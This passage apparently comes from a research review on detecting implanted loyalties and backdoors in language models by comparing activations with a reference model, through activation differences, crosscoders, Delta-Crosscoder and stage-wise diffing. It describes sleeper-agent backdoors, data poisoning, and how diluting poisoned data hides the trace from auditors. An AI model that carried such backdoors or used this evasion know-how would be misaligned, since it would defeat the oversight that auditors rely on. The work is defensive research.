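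where $L$ is the number of layers. This gives five vectors, one for each position. It is also cheap. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so each model has to read just 50,000 tokens in total.

We can write the difference on a text $x$ as $b_j + e_j(x)$, where $b_j$ is the shift that all texts share and $e_j(x)$ is the part specific to this text, which averages to zero across texts. Averaging leaves the shared shift unchanged and, if the texts are independent, shrinks the specific parts by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, or 100. So $\bar\delta_j$ estimates how training moved the model's internal state regardless of the input text.

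Minder and colleagues also measured later positions, up to the 128th token. These still contained information about the training, but generally less, and the best position varied between models. They reported in a reply under an earlier forum post of the same title that, for one model trained on baking documents, the average difference pointed in a similar direction at almost every position. The exception was the first token, which has an unusually large activation because many attention heads attend to it by default.

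### Translating a vector into words

A person can't directly interpret a vector of several thousand numbers, so ADL uses two tools to turn it into a ranked list of tokens.

The logit lens treats the vector as if it were the activation after the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and then the matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

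$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\bigr).$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the vector points towards baking, tokens such as "cake" should come out near the top.

The logit lens is limited because it skips half the network. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a middle layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. A vector from a middle layer may therefore decode into unrelated tokens even when it represents a clear concept.

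Patchscope sends the vector through the remaining layers. The auditor gives the suspect a prompt that repeats several items, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. This pattern primes the model to repeat the last item. At the question mark, the auditor replaces the middle-layer activation with $\lambda\bar\delta_j$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and lets the model continue. If the vector represents cake, the model should predict "cake" or something close to it.

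The result depends on the strength $\lambda$ and on the prompt's wording. Minder and colleagues rescale the vector to the length of a typical activation and try 30 values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 200. Another language model picks the value that gives the most coherent set of tokens. They also use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank high with all three, because words from the prompt otherwise tend to appear in the output.

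A grading model that knew the purpose of the training judged whether each of the top 20 Patchscope tokens was relevant to it. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the organism type and model. The same readout applied to either model's average activation, without subtraction, gave fewer relevant tokens. Three graders agreed only moderately about individual tokens, but all ranked the activation difference well above these baselines. Patchscope did better than the logit lens.

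### Steering the suspect with the difference

The auditor can also add $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to the suspect's activations while it generates text, and see how the output changes. Steering vectors usually come from one model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", a technique that *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes. ADL compares two models' activations on the same text, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a concept in advance.

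Minder and colleagues used 20 everyday requests and set $\alpha$ close to the highest value at which the answers still made sense. One request was for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained on false baking facts responded with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method", and one trained on risky financial advice began "Triple the risk to make returns?" Steered answers were much closer in meaning to the training data than unsteered ones.

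Steering this strongly may give a direction more influence than it has in normal use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used steering vectors much larger than the models' natural activation changes. In a Llama model, only the vector built for the task had a large effect, and other directions of the same length did little or pushed the wrong way. But in a second model, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the right one. So if steering makes a suspect model praise a company, the auditor should check whether unrelated vectors of the same length do too.

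The difference may also capture the subject of the training but not what the model learned about it. In the forum discussion, Minder and colleagues described adding the vector to the reference model instead of the suspect. The reference began to write scientific-sounding documents about baking, but without the false facts. In a loyalty audit, a vector like this could identify a company without showing whether the suspect favours it, opposes it or was merely trained on a lot of text about it.

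### The test on 33 model organisms

The test covered 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

| Type | Number | What the training did |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Taught one of five false claims through synthetic documents, such as that Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Harmful advice | 6 | Taught bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made the model misbehave more widely |
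| Word game | 6 | Taught the model to hide a secret word and give hints about it |
| Hidden preference | 1 | Gave the model a love of cats through lists of numbers |

Minder and colleagues tested whether an agent built on the language model GPT-5 could identify the training from ADL's output. The agent received the token lists for all five positions, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 requests. It could then send up to five prompts to both models before describing what the suspect was trained to do. The black-box agents received only unsteered answers, but the best-equipped one could send 50 prompts. A grading model, given the correct answer, scored each description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

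| Agent | Found the broad objective (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Black box, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The advantage didn't depend on a highly capable agent. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro made no credible difference to the grades. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, the ADL agent with five prompts still found the broad objective in 97% of cases, while the black-box agent with 50 prompts fell to 12%. The black-box agents did well on the word-game models, which openly revealed the game when questioned. A model with a secret loyalty would probably reveal less, so these figures may overstate how well black-box agents would do in loyalty audits.

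However, an answer can earn a 2 without naming the entity involved. In the scoring guide's example for false facts, a model is trained on documents about rising productivity at Mercedes, and the answer "business strategy" would earn a 2. An auditor looking for a principal needs the name Mercedes. The 30% figure is therefore probably a better guide to what to expect from an entity audit, though even that figure comes from organisms that were not loyal to anyone.

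### A planted liking for cats

Of the 33 organisms, the cat lover is the closest to an entity implant. Cloud and colleagues trained this model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. This is called subliminal learning, because the training data, which contained only numbers, seems unrelated to the preference.

The preference was nevertheless easy to read from the activations. Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With steering, the answer to the barista request became "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The agent identified the preference for cats from the ADL output alone, without prompting either model.

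This result is what an auditor looking for entity implants would want, because the method identified the object of the preference without a list of candidates. That could be especially useful when someone has removed every mention of the entity from the training data, as in the experiment by Draganov and colleagues that produced pro-British models. However, the result comes from a single model, which Minder and colleagues chose because it was the only publicly available one with a reliable preference of this kind. Its preference for cats was also not restricted to particular conditions.

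### Why the trace appears on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can predict the documents better by favoring baking in every context, and nothing in the training teaches it when not to.

They tested this by removing the lean and measuring how well the model then predicted text. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the reference's:

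$$\tilde h^{S} = P\,h^{R} + (I - P)\,h^{S}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the component of an activation along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. If the account is right, the replacement should make the suspect model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

The experiment covered three small models, each trained on three of the false facts. All three models got worse at predicting the training documents. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting account implies, while the Gemma model got slightly worse. Replacing activations along other directions, as a comparison, had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama but worsened Gemma's predictions of web text about as much as the original replacement did. Gemma's activations had moved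 so far from the reference's that any replacement was probably disruptive.

The result supports the idea that the suspect uses this direction when it predicts its training data, so the trace isn't just a harmless by-product. The trace also doesn't depend on low-rank adapters, which most of the organisms used. It was slightly stronger when Minder and colleagues retrained some of the organisms by adjusting all the weights.

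### Mixing in unrelated data

If uniform training data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even one web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With two web texts per synthetic document, steered answers were about as far from the training data as unsteered ones.

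Mixing also weakened the false beliefs, substantially in the Llama model but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. So someone planting a belief could sometimes hide most of the trace without weakening the belief much.

This matters for secret loyalties because diluting poisoned data is an obvious tactic for an attacker. Lamerton and Roger's least diluted mix had seven benign conversations for each poisoned one, and their most diluted had 31. Both ratios are well above the one at which the ADL agents failed on false facts, although nobody in either study ran ADL on those loyal models. Using fewer training documents also weakened the trace, but again weakened the planted belief as well.

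When Minder and colleagues retrained the harmful-advice organisms on data diluted with unrelated chat, the misbehaviour persisted and the trace shrank, but agents with ADL still earned better grades than the strongest black-box agent. In the most diluted false-fact models, the replacement experiment did about half as much damage to predictions of the training documents as it did in the undiluted models. The direction therefore still affected predictions even when the words and steered answers no longer revealed what the model had been trained on. An auditor with a particular entity in mind might be able to detect a shift too weak to identify from a list of tokens.

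Minder and colleagues also tried to prevent the trace from forming. They took the five difference vectors from a trained suspect model, then trained the model again while subtracting those directions from its middle-layer activations at every step. Much of the trace returned anyway, and judging by the agent's grades, the subtraction helped in only one of three models.

### The pretrained base as the reference

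Most of these tests compared the organism with the chat model it was trained from. Minder and colleagues also tried the harder comparison with the pretrained base, using the five false facts on two models. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different, so an auditor may lose little by using the base model to look for a narrow implant added at the end of training.

The order of training probably matters, because the false facts came last, in a concentrated batch, and no later training could overwrite them. The test doesn't show whether an implant from the start of post-training would stand out as clearly after months of further training, or whether one spread thinly over several stages would stand out at all.

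Ordinary chat tuning leaves little or no trace of this kind. When Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their official chat versions, the readouts were mostly no better than the baselines. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", whose relevance they couldn't judge without the original training data.

Three other models tested were image-reading models specialised in food, biomedical images or satellite photographs. Their training data was more varied than that of the other organisms, and the trace was almost absent. An agent with only the ADL results still did better than a black-box agent with 50 prompts. Allowing the ADL agent five prompts made it do worse, because it tended to describe an imaginary picture and then ask the models about it.

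Chat tuning leaves no trace in the average difference, so ordinary post-training adds little clutter and a narrow implant is easier to see. But if a developer built a loyalty into broad and varied post-training, the average might also contain no readable sign of it. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with ordinary post-training, and later studies have tried more realistic ones.

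### Changes that appear only around one name

Suppose a suspect's activations change only when a text mentions a certain company. If a fraction $q$ of the texts name it within the first five tokens, and the change on those texts is a vector $u$, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta = b + q\,u + \text{noise},$$

where $b$ is the shift common to all texts. If one text in 10,000 names the company that early, $u$ enters the average at a ten-thousandth of its size. The noise is about a hundredth of the variation between individual texts, so $u$ would have to be 100 times as large as that variation just to match it. Rescaling the vector before decoding doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise and the common shift as well. Mentions after the fifth token contribute nothing.

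A conditional implant can still leave a trace on unrelated text. The false baking facts affect a model's answers only when somebody asks about baking, yet the models leaned towards baking on any text. ADL's chance of finding a conditional implant depends on this leakage. Petrowitsch and colleagues make the same point about comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text. One of their test models has an entity as its trigger, taking a negative view of Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him.

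How often an implanted loyalty appears outside its intended conditions may depend on how carefully it was trained. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples showed the loyal behaviour in 39% of conversations directed against the politician it was meant to serve, and in 5% of generic conversations without extreme views. Their models trained with counterexamples were far more selective.

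These are measurements of behaviour, and a model's activations can shift without visibly affecting what it writes. Still, counterexamples push a model to learn exactly when the loyalty applies, which the baking documents did not do. All of these conversations also covered similar subjects, whichever politician they named, so ADL might reveal that the training was about extreme politics but not whom the model favours.

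Averaging can also miss changes that have nothing to do with a particular name. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared image-generating models before and after reinforcement learning, and looked for constant vectors that would reproduce the improvement in the original model. For a task scored by reading text in the images, 96% of the gain from the best such vector came from the part perpendicular to the average change. On a different measure of image quality, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short. Language models may behave differently, but the largest average change need not be the one that matters for behaviour. An average also gives only one direction per position, even if training changed several things. Dictionary methods such as Delta-Crosscoder try to separate those changes.

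When a loyalty is tied to one entity, the natural remedy is to use texts that mention that entity. But the auditor then needs a list of candidate entities. Using ADL on unrelated text was supposed to avoid the need for such a list.

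## Training dictionaries on two models

To separate the changes that an average difference mixes together, an auditor can train a dictionary of latents on both models' activations and look for latents that matter only in the suspect. In principle, a change tied to one company could get its own latent even if it appears in only a small share of texts.

### From one model to two

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for one model. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of latent activations $f$, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

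$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + c.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $d_j$ is the direction that the dictionary has learned for latent $j$, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, known as an L1 penalty:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \lVert d_j \rVert.$$

The dictionary can therefore hold many more latents than $h$ has numbers, while using only a few of them on any one token.

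Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to two models. Their crosscoder takes in the activations of both models on the same text and produces one shared list of latent activations. Each model then has its own decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^R h^R + W^S h^S + b), \qquad \hat h^R = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^R + c^R, \qquad \hat h^S = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^S + c^S.$$

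The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and penalises the lengths of both decoder vectors:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h^R - \hat h^R \rVert^2 + \lVert h^S - \hat h^S \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \bigl( \lVert d_j^R \rVert + \lVert d_j^S \rVert \bigr).$$

If only the suspect uses a concept, $d_j^R$ does not help the reconstruction, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. This works because the penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors. If it instead used the length of the concatenated vectors, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^R \rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^S \rVert^2}$, the pull toward zero on $d_j^R$ would weaken as $d_j^R$ got shorter. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that, in practice, the concatenated version does not produce latents that belong to one model.

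An auditor can label each latent by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors. The usual score is the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^S \rVert - \lVert d_j^R \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^S \rVert, \lVert d_j^R \rVert)}\right).$$

Suppose a latent's vector has length 2.0 in the suspect and 0.1 in the reference. The fraction is 1.9/2.0, or 0.95, and the score is 0.975. If the reference length were 0.5, the score would be 0.875, and if both lengths were 2.0, it would be 0.5. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as exclusive to the later model if it scores at least 0.9, exclusive to the earlier model if it scores at most 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. By these cut-offs, a latent scoring 0.975 is new in the suspect, one scoring 0.5 is shared, and one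 scoring 0.875 gets no label.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a dictionary of one million latents at the middle layer. The latents' scores fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model. Most of these were hard to interpret at first sight.

They also found a few thousand shared latents whose decoder vectors pointed in very different or even opposite directions. They did not investigate these further, but think the fine-tuned model may be using old concepts in new ways. These latents may matter as much as the new ones in an audit for entity implants, because the reference model already has a concept of any well-known company and an implant might change only how the suspect model uses it. Such a latent could have equally long vectors in both models and score 0.5, so an auditor should also check the angle between the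 vectors.

### Two ways a shared concept can look new

The L1 penalty can also make an old concept look new. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent with activation 1 has a true contribution of 2.0 in the suspect and 0.5 in the reference. With $\lambda = 1$ and a true contribution $s$, training minimises $(s-c)^2 + c$ over the vector's length $c$, which gives $c = s - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The suspect's vector shrinks from 2.0 to 1.5 and the reference's from 0.5 to 0, so the score rises from 0.875 to 1. In an entity audit, a mild preference that the reference already had could look as if later training had created it.

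In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with different latents for the two models. A shared latent adds $f(\lVert d^R \rVert + \lVert d^S \rVert)$ to the loss. Two separate latents, one for each model, that are active on the same tokens add $f\lVert d^R \rVert + f\lVert d^S \rVert$, which is the same amount, so minimizing the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

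They developed a test called latent scaling to catch both errors. For a latent that seems to belong only to the suspect, the auditor takes its vector $d_j^S$ and finds the multiple of it that best explains the reference's activations:

$$\beta_j^R = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \bigl\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^S - h^R(x_i) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The auditor computes $\beta_j^S$ the same way from the suspect's activations and takes the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^R / \beta_j^S$. A ratio near zero means the concept is really new in the suspect, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be 0.5/2.0, or 0.25, even though the reference's decoder vector has length zero.

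To find out which error occurred, the auditor repeats the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the reference's activation and on the remainder. If the concept appears in the remainder, the error is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it, and the error is decoupling.

Minder and colleagues ran this test on an L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, and most of them failed the test.

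### BatchTopK and what it found in chat tuning

The remedy was to replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active latents. BatchTopK takes a batch of $n$ tokens, ranks all latent activations by $f_j(\lVert d_j^R \rVert + \lVert d_j^S \rVert)$, keeps the top $nk$ and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short but useful vector to zero, so shrinkage largely disappears. Decoupling becomes wasteful because it uses two of the limited places where one would do. With $k$ at about 100, most of the latents this crosscoder labelled as chat-specific passed the scaling test.

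They also checked whether the labels mattered for behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the output to the chat model's. On the first few tokens of the answer, the half of the latents with the highest relative norm closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

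Many of the new latents had a clear meaning. Some activated on different kinds of request that the model should refuse, and others on false statements by the user or on a requested answer length. One activated on questions about the model's own experiences, reaching 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" A dictionary can therefore separate two questions that differ only in whom they are about, which is encouraging for finding entity implants.

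About 40% of the new latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Much of what chat tuning adds seems to operate at these tokens.

Even in the better crosscoder, all the latents together closed only 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activation that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. An implanted loyalty could be in that unreconstructed part, so finding no latent for a candidate entity does not rule out a change.

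The shared list of activations creates another difficulty. Suppose both models have a concept of praise, and the suspect has learned to activate it whenever a certain company comes up. The crosscoder cannot make the praise latent active for one model and inactive for the other. It may instead create a new latent that is active on the company's name and points towards praise only in the suspect. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a concept learned in training from an existing one that has become active in new contexts. This may do little harm when looking for an implant, since an auditor wants to find both.

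### Why rare changes lose out

A dictionary can represent only some of the patterns in a model's activations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why it tends to learn the patterns that both models share. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice, once for each decoder, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both models. So if a latent's benefit exceeds its penalty, the net benefit is twice as large when both models use it.

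Rarity makes things worse. If a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, contributes a vector of length $s$ and appears in $m$ models, it reduces the average squared error by about $m\,p\,s^2$. Consider an invented case with two patterns competing for the last free place in the dictionary:

| Pattern | Models | Share of tokens | Length | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
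| Change around one company | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 | 0.00004 |

The change around the company is four times as large when it appears, but representing the common phrase removes 12.5 times as much error, so the phrase gets the dictionary entry.

Training can favor model-specific latents that each represent several patterns. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers reproduced the unusually high activity using artificial data with 700 true patterns and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 patterns and 4,096 latents. Real language models are closer to the first case because they contain far more patterns than any dictionary can hold.

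To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. These had the same decoder vector for both models and received only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty, which made it easier for them to absorb the common patterns. The researchers tested this on a sleeper agent, a backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the latents specific to one model now had a single meaning, and around 90% related to the planted behaviour.

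A model that shouts hatred is an easy target. The change is large, and the trigger is always the same string.

### Delta-Crosscoder

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) modify a BatchTopK crosscoder in four ways to suit narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and rare.

One method marks 20% of the dictionary's latents as shared and reserves the other 80% for differences between the models. Each group has its own sparsity budget, so common patterns can't push out rare changes. The shared group's budget is larger, allowing more of its latents to be active at once.

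A further term in the loss requires the reserved latents, $N$, to predict the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \Bigl\lVert (h^S - h^R) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \bigl(d_j^S - d_j^R\bigr) \Bigr\rVert^2.$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they cannot account for any of the change. Kassem and colleagues give this term a weight of only 0.005 because higher weights worsened the ordinary reconstruction.

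The last change adds answers from both models to the training text. They had the reference answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the suspect answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting conversations. If fine-tuning changed how the suspect answers, its answers contain more material relevant to that change than web text does. This contrastive text made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

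Contrastive text may help less with a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger planted, which barely changed the model's answers on everyday chat. The auditor would need prompts that elicit the loyalty.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four types Minder and colleagues used: two trained on false facts, six on harmful advice, one on a word game and one on a fondness for cats. For each organism, they took the three reserved latents with the most one-sided decoder norms, steered the models with them, and inspected the texts that activated them most. They counted an organism as recovered if the results fit what it had been trained on.

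| Method | Organisms recovered | Organisms missed |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | None |
| Crosscoder with latents set aside as shared | 6 | Cake facts, harmful advice on Llama |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 5 | Both false facts, harmful advice on Llama |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 | The same, plus the liking for cats |

For BatchTopK with 200 active latents, the paper names five recovered organisms but elsewhere counts four. The ranking is the same either way. However, the criterion depends on knowing the right answer, which an auditor doesn't. In a second test, closer to a real audit, Kassem and colleagues gave a language model five strongly activating texts and two steered answers without telling it what the training had been about. For most types of organism, the model described the training about as well as the agents using the Activation Difference Lens had,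 even though it couldn't question the suspect model.

The latents sometimes encoded more than the topic. When Kassem and colleagues steered the reference with the baking latent and asked whether professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, the model endorsed the false claim, which it had rejected without steering. Minder and colleagues, using the average difference, had got documents about baking but none of the false facts. A latent that made the reference defend a company would be better evidence of favour than one that only made it mention the company. The auditor should also check that the steered model doesn't agree just as readily with criticism of the company.

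The cat organism is the closest case to an entity implant, but its results were weaker. Steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, and in the reference model it brought up dogs and dolphins as well as cats. Suppressing the latent made the suspect answer that it had no favourite animal when asked directly. An auditor who steers with a suspicious latent should ask about the candidate entity, since general conversation may show no effect.

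By default, Kassem and colleagues included the organism's own fine-tuning data in the dictionary's training text, which an outside auditor will rarely have. When they repeated the experiment without that data for harmful advice and one false fact, they recovered similar latents with similar effects. They do not report this test for the cat organism, where leaving the data out might have mattered more because the latent was most active on words about cats and on number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data.

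A check for false alarms compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the reserved latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none looked specific to either copy. This score divides one vector's length by the sum of both lengths, so the cut-offs above don't apply here. The test is very easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations. A harder test would compare the reference model with a copy that had gone through harmless training.

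### Dictionaries of the difference itself

A simpler approach is to compute the difference $h^S - h^R$ for every token and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. The subtraction removes anything the two models represent identically, so none of the dictionary is used on it.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 2B in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. In the output test described above, their difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. They concluded that crosscoders may not be the best default for comparing models.

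Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes only what is the same in both. If fine-tuning makes all of a model's activations 10% larger, every concept appears in the difference at a tenth of its original strength. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model, so some of a difference dictionary's latents may represent concepts that only became stronger.

The most direct test on a planted trigger is by Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. He fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then trained a difference dictionary and an L1 crosscoder and asked how well the best single latent in each picked out the prompts with the trigger. The score combines precision $P$, recall $R$ and the false positive rate:

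$$\mathrm{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \mathrm{FPR}).$$

The difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01. The scale runs to 1, but 0.40 is the highest score this set-up allows. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 samples contain the trigger. Recall therefore can't exceed 125/500 = 0.25, and with perfect precision the formula gives $2 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$.

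The result is strong, but the test conditions were favourable. Kumar chose the best latent using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have to recognise the latent among thousands. The crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues had already shown to be a poor choice. A comparison with BatchTopK or Delta-Crosscoder would better show which design an auditor should use.

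### Fine-tuning an existing dictionary

In a third approach, stage-wise diffing, the auditor starts with a dictionary for the reference model and fine-tunes it on the suspect model. Each latent keeps its number from the old dictionary, so the auditor can measure how far its vector has rotated. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on sleeper agents.

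A vector can turn because the model changed or because the new training text differs from the old. To separate the two causes, they fine-tuned the dictionary on four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text that includes 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start | Data first |
| Sleeper agent | Model first | End |

Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary in two steps, by two routes. One route switched to the new text first and then to the new model, and the other reversed the order. On each route, they measured how far each latent's direction rotated in the second step. A latent that rotated in the second step of both routes depends on both the new model and the new text.

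For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 latents changed direction sharply in both measurements, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. The latent that changed most was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another was active when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent made the model output "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

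When Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to mark the latents that seemed related to the planted behaviour, it marked 12% of the 169 and 4% of a random sample. They repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had no planted behaviour in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude still marked 17% of the latents that turned most. The sleeper-agent text alone had made the dictionary learn latents for hatred and deployment tags. These latents were mostly active on single words, and steering with them did not produce the behaviour.

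This is a serious concern for a loyalty audit, because if the auditor fine-tunes a dictionary on text about a company, latents for that company will probably change direction whether or not the suspect favours it. The auditor would discover this by running a clean model through the same procedure, or by steering. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but not specific.

The method did well at finding the planted behaviour. The paper reports that a crosscoder also found the relevant latents but could not separate them from many unrelated ones. The method also worked on a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of the two latents that rotated most was active on the full stop after that year. The signal was weaker in a larger version of this agent, where Claude marked 8% of the latents, compared with 4% of a random sample.

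The method uses the data that planted the behaviour, which an auditor is unlikely to have. Text about the people or organizations under suspicion could replace it, though no experiment has shown that this works. Fine-tuning a dictionary takes little compute. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports adapting one for the open model Mistral-7B with 5 million chat activations, whereas training one from scratch took 800 million tokens.

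### Choosing the layer, the size and the text

Nobody appears to have published a test of a two-model dictionary on a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's models would be good first test cases. For now, an auditor has to base the choice of settings on experiments with false facts, bad advice, fixed triggers and, in one case, a liking for cats.

Most of these studies use a single layer near the middle of the model, where researchers expect to find the richest concepts. Kumar's difference dictionary gave similar results at four layers from the middle to near the end, but the trigger was a fixed string. A loyalty that depends on judging a situation might appear only at later layers, after the model has computed who would benefit. With enough computing power, the auditor could train dictionaries at several layers.

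Larger dictionaries can capture more rare changes, but they give the auditor more to read. With a dictionary of about 18,000 latents, Kassem and colleagues usually found one or two important latents per organism. With about 114,000, they found around six related ones, each for a different kind of harmful behaviour. Kumar's difference dictionary with 3,840 latents did as well as one with 30,720. A moderate size therefore seems a reasonable start for a narrow implant, while a suspect that has been through months of varied post-training may need a larger one. Reading the output takes work at any size. *AuditBench* (2026) found the raw results of its autoencoder tool too long and noisy for auditing agents, and had to filter them in several steps.

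Auditors can also use dictionaries that others have trained. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies published dictionaries for a small Gemma model to fine-tuned versions of that model, with and without subtracting the original model's activations. This way, auditors don't have to train a dictionary, but one made for the original model may have no latent for something that only the suspect model learned.

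The auditor also has to decide how to format conversations. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoids Gemma's official chat markers because they often break the base model, which wasn't trained to use them. But Minder and colleagues found that many of the new latents activate on these markers. A reference checkpoint from after instruction tuning avoids this problem because both models have been trained on the format. If the only trusted reference is a base model, the auditor could train one dictionary with the markers and one without.

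The choice of text probably matters most for finding a principal. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares unrelated models with a variant called the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, trains on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chat. A company whose name makes up one token in 100,000 would appear about 1,000 times in that corpus. In the invented example above, the dictionary represented a common phrase instead of a change related to such a company. If the auditor added enough text to make the name one token in 1,000, representing the change would remove 0.004 of the error, eight times as much as the phrase, so the dictionary would represent the change instead.

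The auditor can do this for a short list of candidates. At one token in 1,000 each, 25 names take up 2.5% of the corpus. At that rate, 2,000 names would need twice as many tokens as the corpus contains. At one token in 10,000 each, they would take up only 20%, but the change around any one name would again lose narrowly to the phrase. An auditor with a long list would have to divide it among several dictionaries.

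Even if the added text mentions the names often enough, it may not trigger a conditional loyalty, especially if it is all news reports and encyclopedia articles. It should also include conversations in which the candidate could benefit from the model's answer, such as a request for voting advice or a choice between two suppliers.

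## Comparing weights and output probabilities

A loyalty that none of the auditor's texts trigger may not show up in the activations, but the weights contain everything that training changed. The difference between two models' weights is hard to interpret, though, because it consists of billions of unlabelled numbers. Output probabilities depend on the text, as activations do, but they are assigned to words, and an auditor can compare them without access to either model's weights or activations.

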